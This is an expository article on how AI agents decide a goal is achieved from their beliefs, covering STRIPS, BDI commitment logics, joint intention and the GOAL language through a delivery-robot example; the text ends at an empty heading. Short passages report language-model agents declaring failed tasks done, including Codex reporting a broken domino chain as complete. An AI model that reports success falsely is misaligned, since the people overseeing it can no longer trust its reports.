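# When an agent judges its goal achieved by its own beliefs, and what happens when those beliefs are false

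## How an agent decides that its goal is achieved

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Researchers usually write the goal as a condition on the world, a statement that must be true for the agent to have succeeded. If a delivery robot's goal is "the parcel is in room 4", that statement is its *goal condition*, written φ (phi). The condition is about the parcel and the room, not the robot, its cameras or its memory.

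The robot uses only its memory to decide when to stop. An agent's *belief state* is everything it currently takes to be true. It may be a list of sentences, a set of situations the agent considers possible, or a probability distribution over such situations. (These contents are called beliefs because they guide what the agent does; a robot needs no inner life to have beliefs in this sense.) The *goal test* is the check by which the agent decides that it has achieved its goal. In most designs, it checks whether φ follows from the belief state, so the robot's test does not examine the parcel itself.

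### The goal test in STRIPS

STRIPS, a planning program that Fikes and Nilsson described in *STRIPS* (1971), is an early and clear case. They wrote it at the Stanford Research Institute for a wheeled robot that became known as Shakey. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to one in which the goal holds. STRIPS represents a situation by a *world model*, a set of formulas in first-order predicate calculus (the standard logic of objects and their relations), and the goal by another formula. Its test problems take place in a corridor with four rooms, so it can represent the delivery robot's task with little change. The goal becomes INROOM(PARCEL, ROOM4), and the initial world model might contain INROOM(PARCEL, ROOM1).

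STRIPS first tests whether its world model already satisfies the goal. A theorem prover adds the negation of the goal to the model and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the goal follows from the model, and Fikes and Nilsson call the task "trivially solved" because the plan is empty. If it finds none within a set amount of effort, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the "difference" between the model and the goal, and looks for an operator that would let the proof continue. An operator describes an action and has a precondition, a list of formulas to delete from the model and a list of formulas to add. An operator for carrying the parcel from room 1 to room 4 would delete INROOM(PARCEL, ROOM1) and add INROOM(PARCEL, ROOM4). STRIPS applies the operator to produce a new model, then runs the prover again, which now finds a proof at once. In an earlier technical note, also titled *STRIPS*,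 Nilsson and Fikes (1970) wrote that at this point the program "would conclude that the goal is satisfied".

No parcel has moved yet, because planning changes only the model. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish the operator, which makes those changes, from the action routine, which later drives the motors. In one of their examples, STRIPS found a six-step plan in which the robot pushes a box to a high light switch, climbs on the box and turns on the light, but the actual robot could neither climb boxes nor work light switches.

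Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that when Shakey carried out a plan, it often reached a different state from the one the planner expected, because of faults in the world model, the robot's moving parts, or both. They therefore added an execution monitor. After each step, it checked whether the goal was true, then whether the conditions for the last step of the plan held, and so on backwards through the plan until it found a step from which to resume. This let the robot skip steps that had become unnecessary by luck and retry steps that had failed. But the monitor treated sensor feedback as correct. It did not consider sensor error when a condition came out false, or seek more data when it could not determine whether a condition was true.

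### What the goal is about and what the agent tests

Later work on agent programming uses separate symbols for the world and the agent's beliefs. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues describe a goal as a state of the world that the agent seeks, written Env ⊨ s, which means that s is true in the environment. The agent runs the instruction Goal(s, P, f), or "achieve s using the plans P, failing if f becomes true". Both s and f are formulas over the agent's beliefs, so the program checks whether s follows from the belief state B, written B ⊨ s. This check gives the right answer about the environment as long as B and Env agree about s, but nothing in the instruction ensures that they do.

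The same paper uses the example of a hungry cat to distinguish the success of a goal from the success of a plan. The cat plans to jump onto a chair and then onto a table with food on it. If someone moves the food first, the cat can complete every jump and arrive at an empty table. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it only ran through a list of instructions (drive to room 4, lower the tray, drive back) and then stopped. Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, a survey of the field, calls such procedures "goals-to-do" and contrasts them with "goals-to-be", which describe the state sought. An agent with only a goal-to-do has no goal test in the sense used here. A test on beliefs has weaknesses, but it is an improvement because it at least lets the cat notice that the table is empty.

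### The four combinations of belief and truth

The parcel may or may not be in room 4, and the robot may or may not believe it is there, which gives four cases.

| | φ is true: the parcel is in room 4 | φ is false: the parcel is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot believes φ** | Correct stop | False achievement: the robot stops, or never starts, and the parcel is not there |
| **The robot does not believe φ** | Missed achievement: the robot works on something already done | Correct continuation |

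The bottom row covers a robot that believes the parcel is elsewhere and also a robot that has no view on the matter.

False achievement is probably harder to recover from than missed achievement, because a robot that has stopped working on the delivery has usually also stopped looking for the parcel. In missed achievement, the robot keeps moving and observing, so it may come across the parcel in room 4. It can still do damage before then, for instance by fetching a duplicate.

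The table does not cover giving up. A robot that wrongly believes room 4 has been locked for good may abandon the delivery even though it knows the parcel is not there. Its mistake concerns the failure condition f, and the rules for when an agent may drop a goal, known as commitment strategies, have a separate logic. The difference between giving up and declaring a task done matters when reading test results. In *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed runs and declared the task done in 24%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declared the task done in 45%. Only the declarations could be cases of false achievement. These percentages are shares of failed runs, so they do not show how often either model failed.

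### Wrong, stale and incomplete beliefs

If φ follows from B and every sentence in B is true, then φ is true. False achievement therefore requires at least one false belief, provided that the agent reasons validly. Missed achievement can occur without any false beliefs, because everything a robot has recorded may be true and still not include the record it needs to infer φ.

A *wrong* belief is false from the moment the agent forms it. Suppose the robot misreads a door sign, puts the parcel down in room 3 and records it as being in room 4. The goal test succeeds and the robot leaves, which is a case of false achievement. A wrong record can also keep the robot from starting. If the mailroom's database wrongly lists the parcel as already in room 4, the robot does nothing, as Winikoff and colleagues require when a goal already holds. A wrong belief can also keep the robot working after it has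 achieved its goal. If the robot delivers the parcel correctly but a faulty tray sensor still registers the parcel's weight, the robot believes it is carrying the parcel and keeps trying to deliver it.

A *stale* belief was true when the agent formed it and has since become false without the agent noticing. Suppose the robot's goal is to have a parcel in room 4 and a letter in room 2. It delivers the parcel at ten o'clock, and five minutes later someone moves the parcel to room 1. At ten past, the robot delivers the letter and stops, because it believes both items are in place. Its sensors made no error, so better sensors in room 4 at ten o'clock would not have helped. Staleness also produces missed achievement. If the robot believes the parcel is in room 1 and a colleague then takes it to room 4, the robot still sets off for room 1 to fetch it.

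The design of STRIPS lets its beliefs go stale. A full description of an action would have to list everything the action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it by naming only the relations that an operator affects and assuming that all the others stay valid. According to the 1993 retrospective, STRIPS also assumed that nothing changes except through the planned actions. That assumption is reasonable in a building without people. But if someone else takes the parcel out of the room, INROOM(PARCEL, ROOM4) stays in the model until an operator deletes it or an observation corrects it.

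An *incomplete* belief state settles neither φ nor its negation, as might happen if the robot restarted and lost its log. If STRIPS cannot prove that the parcel is in room 4, it treats the failed proof as a difference to reduce, just as it would if it had proved that the parcel was somewhere else. If the parcel is already in room 4, the result is missed achievement. The carrying operator has a starting room as a precondition, so if the model contains no location for the parcel, the search finds no first step and the robot may fail to produce any plan for a delivery it has already completed. The theorem prover's limit on effort can have the same effect even when φ follows from the model, because STRIPS treats a proof that isn't found in time as a failed proof.

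The proviso about valid reasoning matters because agents built on language models do not run a theorem prover over their records. *RUIBench* (2026), a study of interfaces through which such agents operate robots, describes a simulated task in which the agent, Codex, had to stand dominoes in a chain leading to a bell. Codex reported four upright dominoes in a chain and added that one of them had fallen. The fallen domino broke the chain. If the report reflects what Codex took to be true, it already believed that a domino had fallen, and its mistake was to infer φ from its beliefs.

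### Goals to reach and goals to keep

"The parcel is in room 4" can express two different tasks. As an *achievement goal*, it requires the robot to get the parcel to room 4, and the robot drops the goal once it believes the parcel is there. As a *maintenance goal*, it requires the robot to keep the parcel there, perhaps until the recipient has signed for it. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard example of a Mars rover that must keep its battery at or above 10%. The rover retains this goal even while the battery is full. When its beliefs entail that the charge has fallen below 10%, it adopts an achievement goal of recharging to at least 30%. A rover that can predict its consumption may act before the charge reaches the threshold.

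Recovery starts when B ⊨ ¬C, where C is the condition to maintain. The agent must believe that C is false; lacking proof of C is not enough. Suppose the robot loses its view of room 4 and discards its last sighting as too old to rely on. If it had an achievement goal tested as in STRIPS, it would act because it could no longer prove that the goal was achieved, but with a maintenance goal it keeps waiting, even if someone has taken the parcel.

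A robot with an outdated belief that its goal is satisfied won't act on either kind of goal until that belief is corrected. A maintenance goal remains in place during that time, so if the robot later sees the parcel in the corridor, it will take the parcel back. A robot that has dropped its achievement goal may see the same parcel and have no reason to act. Whether that is a malfunction depends on what the person who set the goal wanted. Sometimes the robot achieved the goal as written, and the designer should have written a maintenance goal instead.

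### Why a further check yields another belief

The robot can check by driving back to room 4, where its camera produces an image and its software classifies a brown shape as the parcel. The result goes into the belief state, and the goal test still runs on that state. Khan's survey describes how formal theories of agents treat sensing. The agent begins with a set of worlds that it considers possible, and an observation removes those that differ from the real world on the fact in question. The smaller set that remains is a new belief state. This description assumes that the sensor is right. Simpler machines have the same problem. A lift motor that cuts out when a floor switch closes has little that anyone would call a belief, but it still depends on a switch that can stick.

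Some philosophers have taken this thought further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes an argument, advanced by the logical positivists Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel, that we cannot "get outside" our beliefs and compare them with the facts. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the same encyclopedia, quotes Donald Davidson's claim that "nothing can count as a reason for a belief except another belief". Some have concluded that truth itself consists in beliefs fitting together. The account of the delivery robot doesn't depend on these claims. As the encyclopedia notes, one can hold that fit with other beliefs is the *test* of truth while truth consists in agreement with the facts, and most agent designs treat a goal this way. Many philosophers would say the robot knows where the parcel is if its belief is true and was formed in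 a reliable way, even though it has no separate access to the parcel to check that belief.

Checking again is still worthwhile. In the domino case, the same model recognized the failure when the researchers gave it only the camera images in a fresh context. A second check helps to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first, and an agent that works with probabilities can estimate the value of another check. Designers mostly accept the remaining risk. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, state the usual working assumption that an agent's beliefs are generally true but not guaranteed to be.

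### What different kinds of evidence can show

An outside observer can sometimes make the comparison that the agent cannot. In a simulator, researchers can read the *ground truth*, the state of the world independent of the agent. *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of language models that control a simulated household robot, compares that state with the model's own verdict after the model ends the task, and sorts the trials into the same four combinations as the table above. Experiments like this can measure how often an agent is wrong about its success on the tasks tested, but their design can also hide one of the errors. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures* (2026) records the true position of the object separately from a success signal computed from the robot's readings of its own body. It keeps only the episodes in which the signal indicated success, so its data can reveal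 false achievements but not missed ones.

Experimenters also have to infer an agent's belief from a report or a button press. When they deliberately give the agent outdated or partial information, they can trace its error to that information. Logical proofs establish what an agent of a given design must do if certain assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold. Philosophical arguments address the prior question of whether the goal φ should be about the parcel itself or about what the robot believes about it. Accident investigators reconstruct what a system had recorded when it acted and what harm the mistake caused. They investigate only when something has gone wrong, so their findings are little help in estimating how common such mistakes are.

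## Logical proofs about agents that drop a goal once they believe it achieved

A robot that stops once it believes the parcel is in room 4 follows a rule about when it may drop a goal. Around 1990, researchers in artificial intelligence wrote several such rules in formal logic and proved that agents obeying them would succeed. The proofs rely at a single step on an assumption that links the agent's beliefs to the world.

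### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, described an agent's commitment to a goal by specifying when the agent can drop it. Their central definition is the *persistent goal*, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates. For a single agent it is:

P-GOAL(φ) ≡ GOAL(LATER φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ), ¬GOAL(LATER φ))

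The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "always, from now on". BEL(φ) means the agent believes φ. LATER φ means φ is false now and true at some later time, and GOAL(LATER φ) means the agent has chosen that LATER φ hold. BEFORE(p, q) means that if q ever becomes true, p becomes true first. In words, the agent has chosen that φ come true later, believes that φ is false now, and will keep its choice until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

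Both conditions for dropping the goal are beliefs. In the formula, φ appears only inside BEL or GOAL, so whether the robot may stop does not depend on where the parcel actually is. The robot can stop because it wrongly believes it has delivered the parcel, or because it wrongly believes the parcel will never reach room 4.

The formula only permits the agent to drop its goal at these points, but another part of Cohen and Levesque's theory requires it to. In their theory, an agent can choose only courses of events that it considers possible. If the parcel is already in room 4 in every course of events the robot considers possible, the robot can no longer choose one in which the parcel has yet to arrive.

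### Three commitment strategies

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated intention as an attitude in its own right, alongside belief and desire (hence "BDI"). In their logic, each possible world is a tree with one past and a future that branches where the agent has a choice of actions. The *belief-accessible* worlds are those the agent considers possible at a given moment. The agent believes φ, written BEL(φ), if φ is true in all of them. If the parcel is in room 4 in one of these worlds and in room 1 in another, the robot believes neither that the parcel is in room 4 nor that it isn't. The axioms for belief require an agent to be consistent and to be aware of what it does and does not believe, but they don't require the actual world to be belief-accessible, so the agent's beliefs can be false.

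Intentions have the same structure. An agent intends whatever is true in all its intention-accessible worlds, the worlds it has committed to trying to realize. A statement about the future is *inevitable* if it is true on every branch and *optional* if it is true on at least one. The formula ◇φ means "φ is true now or at some later time". A robot that intends the delivery therefore has INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), shortened below to INT(φ).

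Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, which differ in when the agent may drop INT(φ).

| Strategy | The agent keeps INT(φ) until | Formula for the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

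Suppose someone bricks up the door of room 4. A single-minded robot drops the delivery when it stops believing there is a way in. A blindly committed robot keeps the intention. Other axioms in the system require an agent to believe that what it intends is possible, so this robot must also keep believing that the parcel can get through.

The single-minded rule also differs from Cohen and Levesque's when an agent's beliefs are incomplete. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, an agent can give up a persistent goal as hopeless only if it believes that φ will never be true. A single-minded agent can give up the goal if it merely lacks the belief that φ is possible. If a robot loses its map and no longer has any belief about whether a route exists, it drops the delivery under the single-minded rule but keeps it as a persistent goal under Cohen and Levesque's.

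### Theorem 1: the agent comes to believe φ

Rao and Georgeff's first theorem is that a blindly committed agent with INT(φ) will inevitably come to believe φ:

INT(φ) → inevitable ◇BEL(φ)

The proof has two premises. The first is the axiom of *no infinite deferral*, under which an agent with an intention eventually gives it up on every branch of the future. The second is blind commitment, written INT(φ) → inevitable (INT(φ) U BEL(φ)). Here U is a weak "until", so INT(φ) U BEL(φ) also holds on a branch where the agent keeps INT(φ) forever and never believes φ.

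1. Suppose the agent has INT(φ) now, and pick any branch of its future.
2. By blind commitment, either the agent believes φ at some point on this branch, or it keeps INT(φ) forever.
3. By no infinite deferral, there is a point on this branch at which the agent no longer has INT(φ), so it does not keep it forever.
4. The agent therefore believes φ at some point on this branch. The same argument works for every branch, so this is inevitable.

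For a single-minded agent, the proof needs the extra premise that the agent keeps believing φ is possible until it believes φ is true. This rules out the case where the agent gives up on φ because it no longer believes φ is possible. For an open-minded agent, the corresponding premise is that it keeps φ as a goal until it believes φ is true.

The proof derives the belief from the premises that the agent eventually drops its intention and that it does so only once it believes the goal achieved. It assumes nothing about sensors or parcels. A robot could have a timer that writes "parcel in room 4" into its memory an hour after it accepts a delivery, whatever has happened, and then drop the intention. This robot satisfies both premises for that delivery, so the theorem holds for it.

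The axiom of no infinite deferral also needs a restriction. In this logic an agent intends every logical truth at every moment, so it can never drop those intentions. If the axiom covered them, it would contradict the rest of the system. Rao and Georgeff suggest limiting the axiom to formulas about actions, but their reason is that agents should be able to keep maintenance goals. The proof needs the axiom only for INT(φ).

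### Theorem 2: from belief to fact

The second theorem adds the *true-belief axiom*, BEL(φ) → φ, which means that all the agent's beliefs are true. Rao and Georgeff call an agent that satisfies it competent, a term they take from Cohen and Levesque. Such an agent may be ignorant of many things, but the actual world is always among the worlds it considers possible.

By Theorem 1, the agent believes φ at some point on every branch. By the true-belief axiom, φ is true at that point. So φ is true at some point on every branch, which gives INT(φ) → inevitable ◇φ.

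Without the axiom, φ may never become true. An example with two worlds, each with a single branch, shows this. In the actual world, *w*, the robot misreads a door sign at 10:05 and leaves the parcel in room 3, where it stays. In the other world, *b*, the robot puts the parcel in room 4 at 10:05, and it stays there. At every moment, *b* is the only world the robot considers possible.

| | 10:00 | 10:05 and after |
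|---|---|---|
| φ in the actual world *w* | false | false |
| φ in the believed world *b* | false | true |
| What the robot believes | ¬φ | φ |
| Intention-accessible worlds | *b* | *b* and *w* |
| Does the robot have INT(φ)? | yes | no |

At 10:00 the robot is committed to realizing *b*, in which the parcel arrives, so it has INT(φ). At 10:05 its intention-accessible worlds expand to include *w*, which Rao and Georgeff allow because an agent's goals and intentions may include worlds that it does not believe possible. The parcel never reaches room 4 in *w*, so the robot no longer intends that it will. Both premises of Theorem 1 hold, because the robot keeps the intention until it believes φ and does not keep it forever. The robot comes to believe φ, as the theorem requires, although φ is false at every moment in *w*. The true-belief axiom already fails at 10:00, when the robot wrongly believes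 that the parcel will reach room 4, and from 10:05 it also fails for φ itself.

### Which beliefs have to be true

The proof of Theorem 2 applies the true-belief axiom once, to φ, at a moment when the agent believes φ. The proof still works if the robot is wrong about its battery, the weather and the contents of the parcel. Cohen and Levesque's own success theorem already requires the agent to be right only about φ. As Creel restates it, φ will eventually be true if the agent has φ as a persistent goal, is always right when it believes φ, and does not come to believe φ impossible before dropping the goal. Its proof follows the same pattern and uses the assumption that no agent pursues a goal forever.

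Rao and Georgeff thought the full axiom would often be difficult for real agents to satisfy, because it requires them to have true beliefs about whether their intentions will be realized. They noted that one could restrict it to beliefs about the present, or about primitive actions, and still prove that the agent succeeds. The restricted axiom is much weaker, but for a goal like the delivery it still assumes that whenever the robot believes the parcel is in room 4, it is there, which amounts to assuming that false achievement never happens. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that φ is true at some moment, and someone may move the parcel a minute later.

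True beliefs do less to prevent an agent from giving up too soon. In Cohen and Levesque's theory a possible world is a single course of events, so BEL(□¬φ) is the belief that φ will never be true, which is weaker than the belief that nothing could make it true. A robot might believe that the parcel will never reach room 4 and abandon it in the corridor. If nobody else delivers it, the belief was true, although the robot could have made the delivery. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent can drop its intention because it lacks a belief. The true-belief axiom does not apply to beliefs an agent lacks, so this agent could be right about everything it believes and still give up a delivery it could have made.

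Ruling out missed achievement would require the converse assumption, φ → BEL(φ), under which the agent believes φ whenever φ is true. With the true-belief axiom, this would make the goal test correct at every moment. A weaker version, φ → inevitable ◇BEL(φ), would allow missed achievement but ensure that it ends. Both theories assume something like the converse for actions. Cohen and Levesque assume that an agent believes it has done a primitive action exactly when it has done it. Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent notices every primitive event, though not whether the event succeeded. Neither theory extends this to goal conditions in general, so both success theorems still hold even if the parcel sits in room 4 for hours before the robot believes it is there.

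The true-belief axiom can prevent one kind of missed achievement if it covers ¬φ as well as φ. An agent can adopt a persistent goal only if it believes ¬φ, so if that belief must be true, it will never adopt a goal that is already achieved. But the agent may later lose track of the parcel and keep pursuing the goal after someone else has delivered the parcel.

### Success without acting

Rao and Georgeff also pointed out that their first two theorems do not use the axiom connecting intention with action, so the agent reaches the same result whether or not it acts intentionally. They objected to the extra premises for single-minded and open-minded agents because these concern what the agent will go on believing or wanting, which the agent cannot enforce.

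Their third theorem tries to remedy this. It assumes that at each moment the agent intends a single primitive action and performs it. It also assumes that if the agent believes before an action that φ will still be reachable afterwards, it keeps this belief after the action. Rao and Georgeff consider the second assumption reasonable in a world free of surprises. A single-minded agent of this kind comes to believe φ, and if it also satisfies the true-belief axiom, it achieves φ. Acting contributes less to the proof than one might expect, because the preserved belief stops the agent from giving up, and the belief in φ then follows from no infinite deferral, as in Theorem 1.

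Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, made this gap his main objection to Cohen and Levesque. In an example that Creel quotes, Singh's goal is for Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, to be on top of Mount Everest. Singh can hold this as a persistent goal, always be right about whether Kohl is on the summit, and never come to believe that Kohl won't get there. The success theorem then implies that Kohl will get there, even if neither man tries to make it happen and Kohl doesn't know that anyone has the goal.

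The theorem is valid, so the trouble must lie in its assumptions. The natural outcome is that Singh hopes forever and Kohl stays at home, but the theory assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever. It also assumes that Singh drops the goal only when he believes it achieved or impossible, so he cannot simply lose interest. Each assumption is reasonable alone, since agents do stop eventually and a committed agent should not stop without a good reason. Together they imply that Singh will eventually believe the goal achieved or impossible. If he never believes the ascent impossible and is never wrong about where Kohl is, Kohl must eventually reach the summit.

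Singh makes the same complaint about Rao and Georgeff in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, a chapter of his book on multiagent systems. He argues that an agent may eventually drop its intentions, but that this change in its internal state cannot force events to happen in the world. He says of the Cohen–Levesque theorem that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence."

The strict conditions for dropping a goal also take no account of the resources needed to pursue it. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh called for a theory that relates commitment to the rationality of limited agents. A robot with a low battery may be right to abandon a delivery it could still make, but the basic definition of a persistent goal does not permit this.

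### Singh's theorem about know-how

Singh proposed different conditions for success in *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*. In that account, an agent achieves φ if it intends φ, knows how to achieve φ, keeps its intention while it makes progress, and performs an action that is sure to keep it on course whenever there is one.

The proof relies mostly on the definition of know-how. Singh represents a way of achieving φ as a finite tree of actions, in which the agent performs one action and then picks a branch according to what has happened. An agent that already knows φ is true knows how to achieve it by doing nothing. It knows how to achieve φ by a single action if it knows that it can perform the action and that it will then know φ, however the action turns out. For a longer tree, it must know which action to take first and know that it will then know how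 to go on. In Singh's example, someone who can dial every combination of a safe is able to open it, but does not know how to open it unless they know which combination is right.

If the conditions hold, each action takes the agent one level down the tree. The tree is finite, so the agent reaches the bottom, where it knows φ and φ is therefore true. Singh does not have to assume, as other theories do, that agents eventually drop their intentions. He observes in *Combining Intentions and Know-How* that if an agent drops an intention on success, then an agent that meets his conditions will eventually drop it.

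Singh still relies on the connection between belief and truth. His logic uses knowledge instead of belief, and an agent can know only what is true, so his definition of know-how in effect includes the true-belief axiom. The theorem doesn't apply to the robot that misreads the door sign. One possible outcome of its last action left it without knowledge of φ, so it didn't know how to deliver the parcel in Singh's sense.

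Requiring the agent to know φ at the end also rules out a form of missed achievement, in which φ is true but the agent does not know it. Singh explains that such an agent might select further actions to achieve φ. The definition therefore excludes plans that could leave the parcel in room 4 without the robot knowing it.

The drawback is that very few agents know how to do anything. Singh concedes in the book chapter that no action can be guaranteed to succeed in real life. For example, he knows how to drive to work, but he will get there only if his car does not break down and the bridge on his route does not collapse. He suggests considering only models of normal conditions, but deciding which models are normal would require predicting when actions are possible and all their effects. He leaves that problem open.

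### A later repair of Cohen and Levesque's theory

Creel's thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out to answer Singh while keeping most of the original theory. A later paper with the same title, by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, gives a shorter version. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger add an assumption they call no infinite deferral, which differs from Rao and Georgeff's axiom of the same name. Under this assumption, if an agent has φ as a persistent goal and does not come to believe φ impossible before dropping it, the agent will at some point intend φ in a strong sense, meaning that it will believe it is about to carry out a particular sequence of actions that will make φ true.

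This ties success to something the agent does. Singh could no longer get Kohl up Everest just by hoping, because he would need a plan he believed was certain to put Kohl on the summit. Creel and colleagues then prove that the agent succeeds if this belief about the plan is true. The true-belief axiom now applies to "these actions will put the parcel in room 4" instead of "the parcel is in room 4". This is a belief about the future, the kind for which Rao and Georgeff thought the axiom hardest to satisfy. The new assumption also guarantees that an agent that does not give up hope will find a plan it is sure of, which seems optimistic for many goals.

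The repair deals with two further objections from Singh, one of which concerns repeated actions. Cohen and Levesque define the intention to perform an action as a persistent goal to have just done it, and an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the condition is false. An agent that has just rung an alarm believes it has just done so, and therefore cannot intend to ring it again straight away. The agent's belief is true here, and the error comes from a goal condition that does not distinguish the second ring from the first. Creel and colleagues solve this by having the agent intend an outcome along with the action. For example, a lumberjack wants each blow to deepen the cut, and someone who rings an alarm again wants to warn the people within earshot at that moment.

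Singh also objected that under the original theory, an agent could not pursue two intentions at once unless it knew in advance how to interleave all the steps. The repaired theory allows weak intentions, which commit the agent to an outcome before it has a complete plan.

### When a team shares the goal

If two agents work on the same goal, one may believe it achieved before the other does. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes illustrate this problem in *On Acting Together* with a convoy of two drivers, in which A leads until B knows the route home. If each driver intends only to do his part, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery as soon as he recognizes the road, and A has to guess why he stopped. If B instead pulls over because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on without him.

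A team member who privately comes to believe φ must drop the goal at once, before there is any *mutual belief*, in which both members believe φ, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. So it would not help simply to treat the team as a single agent and replace belief with mutual belief, because the shared goal would then have to last until both members mutually believed it achieved or impossible.

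Levesque and colleagues therefore define a *weak goal*. A member has φ as a weak goal in any of three situations: it does not yet believe φ and has φ as an ordinary goal; it believes φ and has the goal of making φ mutually believed; or it believes φ will never be true and has the goal of making that mutually believed. With MB for mutual belief, the *joint persistent goal* is roughly:

JPG(φ) ≡ MB(¬φ) ∧ MG(φ) ∧ UNTIL(MB(φ) ∨ MB(□¬φ), WMG(φ))

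MG(φ) means that the members mutually believe they both have φ as a goal, and WMG(φ) is the corresponding condition for weak goals. The full definition also lets the team stop if its members mutually believe that the reason for the goal no longer holds.

The first theorem is that members with a joint persistent goal to achieve φ each have φ as an individual persistent goal. The second is that if one of them privately comes to believe φ, and does not change its mind, it replaces that individual goal with a persistent goal to make φ mutually believed. In the convoy, for example, B must signal when he knows the way. These definitions belong to the theory of joint intention. According to Creel, Jennings's industrial robotics application and STEAM, Tambe's architecture for teams of agents, are based on that theory.

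These conditions depend on what the members believe, so they work the same way when a member is wrong. Suppose robots A and B share the delivery, and A leaves the parcel in room 3, believing it is room 4. A stops trying to deliver the parcel and starts trying to tell B that it has arrived. B keeps working until they mutually believe that it has. Levesque and colleagues accept that a member may waste effort like this, and they justify it by the partner's commitment to tell that member when further work is futile. If A is wrong, B's continued work is not wasted and may get the parcel to room 4.

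B might reply that it has just looked in room 4 and found no parcel. The two robots then have no mutual belief, so B keeps its goal, while A remains committed to persuading B of something false. The theory assumes that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief, so it doesn't cover such disputes. For cases where that assumption fails, Levesque and colleagues suggest using the escape clause, for instance to let the team dissolve the commitment if both members agree that they can't resolve their disagreement.

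If B accepts A's report, the two mutually believe φ and the joint goal ends. Both robots have stopped even though the parcel is in room 3, because the duty to report has spread A's false belief to the whole team.

A's report gives B a chance to catch the mistake, whereas a robot working alone has no partner to catch it. Mutual belief in φ requires both members to believe φ, so if at least one of them is always right when it believes φ, the team will not drop its joint goal as achieved when φ is false. B can catch A's mistake only by checking room 4 itself, which the definition of a joint persistent goal does not require. If B relies only on A's report, it will believe φ whenever A does, including when A is wrong.

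## Goal tests in agent programming languages and what verification proves

An agent can follow a commitment strategy only if its programming language lets it compare its goals with its beliefs. Early agent programming languages mostly lacked this feature because their goals were *procedural* (goals-to-do) rather than *declarative* (goals-to-be).

### Beliefs and goals in GOAL

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, introduced a language called GOAL that has blind commitment built in. A GOAL agent has a *mental state* ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is its belief base and Γ its goal base. Both are sets of logical sentences, and they must meet four conditions:

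- The beliefs in Σ are consistent.
- No goal in Γ follows from Σ.
- Each goal in Γ is consistent in itself.
- If a goal in Γ entails a weaker sentence, that sentence is also in Γ, unless it already follows from Σ.

An agent's goals may contradict each other. It can have both the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema, since it can achieve one after the other. But by the second condition, it can't have a goal that it believes it has already achieved.

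GOAL treats each ordinary action as a change to the agent's beliefs. The programmer supplies a function T, where T(a, Σ) is the belief base after action a. The language then works out what happens to the goals:

M(a, ⟨Σ, Γ⟩) = ⟨T(a, Σ), Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : T(a, Σ) ⊨ ψ}⟩

The agent updates its beliefs and then deletes every goal that follows from the new beliefs. The programmer can also remove goals with a drop action.

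### A failed delivery in GOAL

Suppose p1 means "the parcel is in room 1" and p4 means "the parcel is in room 4". The delivery robot has one rule, B(p1) ∧ G(p4) → do(carry), which lets it carry the parcel if it believes p1 and has p4 as a goal. The programmer assumes that carrying works, so T(carry, Σ) removes p1 from the beliefs and adds p4. On this run, the parcel slides off the tray in the corridor. The table leaves out the weaker sentences that p4 entails.

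| | Where the parcel is | Belief base Σ | Goal base Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | room 1 | p1 | p4 |
| After carry | corridor | p4 | empty |
| Every later step | corridor | p4 | empty |

The update adds p4 to the belief base. The goal p4 now follows from the robot's beliefs, so the goal disappears. The robot's only rule no longer applies, and its mental state never changes again.

GOAL's definition of a run does not include the column for the parcel's location. T takes only the action and the old beliefs as inputs, so carry produces the same new beliefs whether or not the parcel falls. For the same reason, the result of an action such as looking cannot depend on whether the parcel is in room 4. For a robot to learn from its camera, its beliefs need some further input.

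When the recipient complains and asks for the parcel again, the robot cannot accept the request, because in GOAL the action adopt(φ) is undefined if φ already follows from the agent's beliefs. Repeating the request won't help, since it only tries to add a goal and the mistake is in the beliefs. Someone must first remove p4 from the belief base.

Asking for a larger goal only partly works. If the recipient asks for the parcel in room 4 and a letter in room 2, the robot adopts the combined goal and the goal of delivering the letter, but not the goal of delivering the parcel, because it already believes the parcel is delivered. Once it believes it has delivered the letter too, it believes it has achieved the combined goal and stops.

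Whether the robot can recover depends partly on how the programmer grouped its goals. Suppose the robot began with the combined goal, then notices the parcel in the corridor before delivering the letter and deletes p4 from its beliefs. The combined goal is still in Γ and entails p4, so the fourth condition requires p4 to be a goal again. The update rule above only removes goals, so an implementation would need an extra step to restore p4. If the programmer had entered the parcel and the letter as two separate goals, nothing would restore p4 as a goal.

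### What a separate test of success gains

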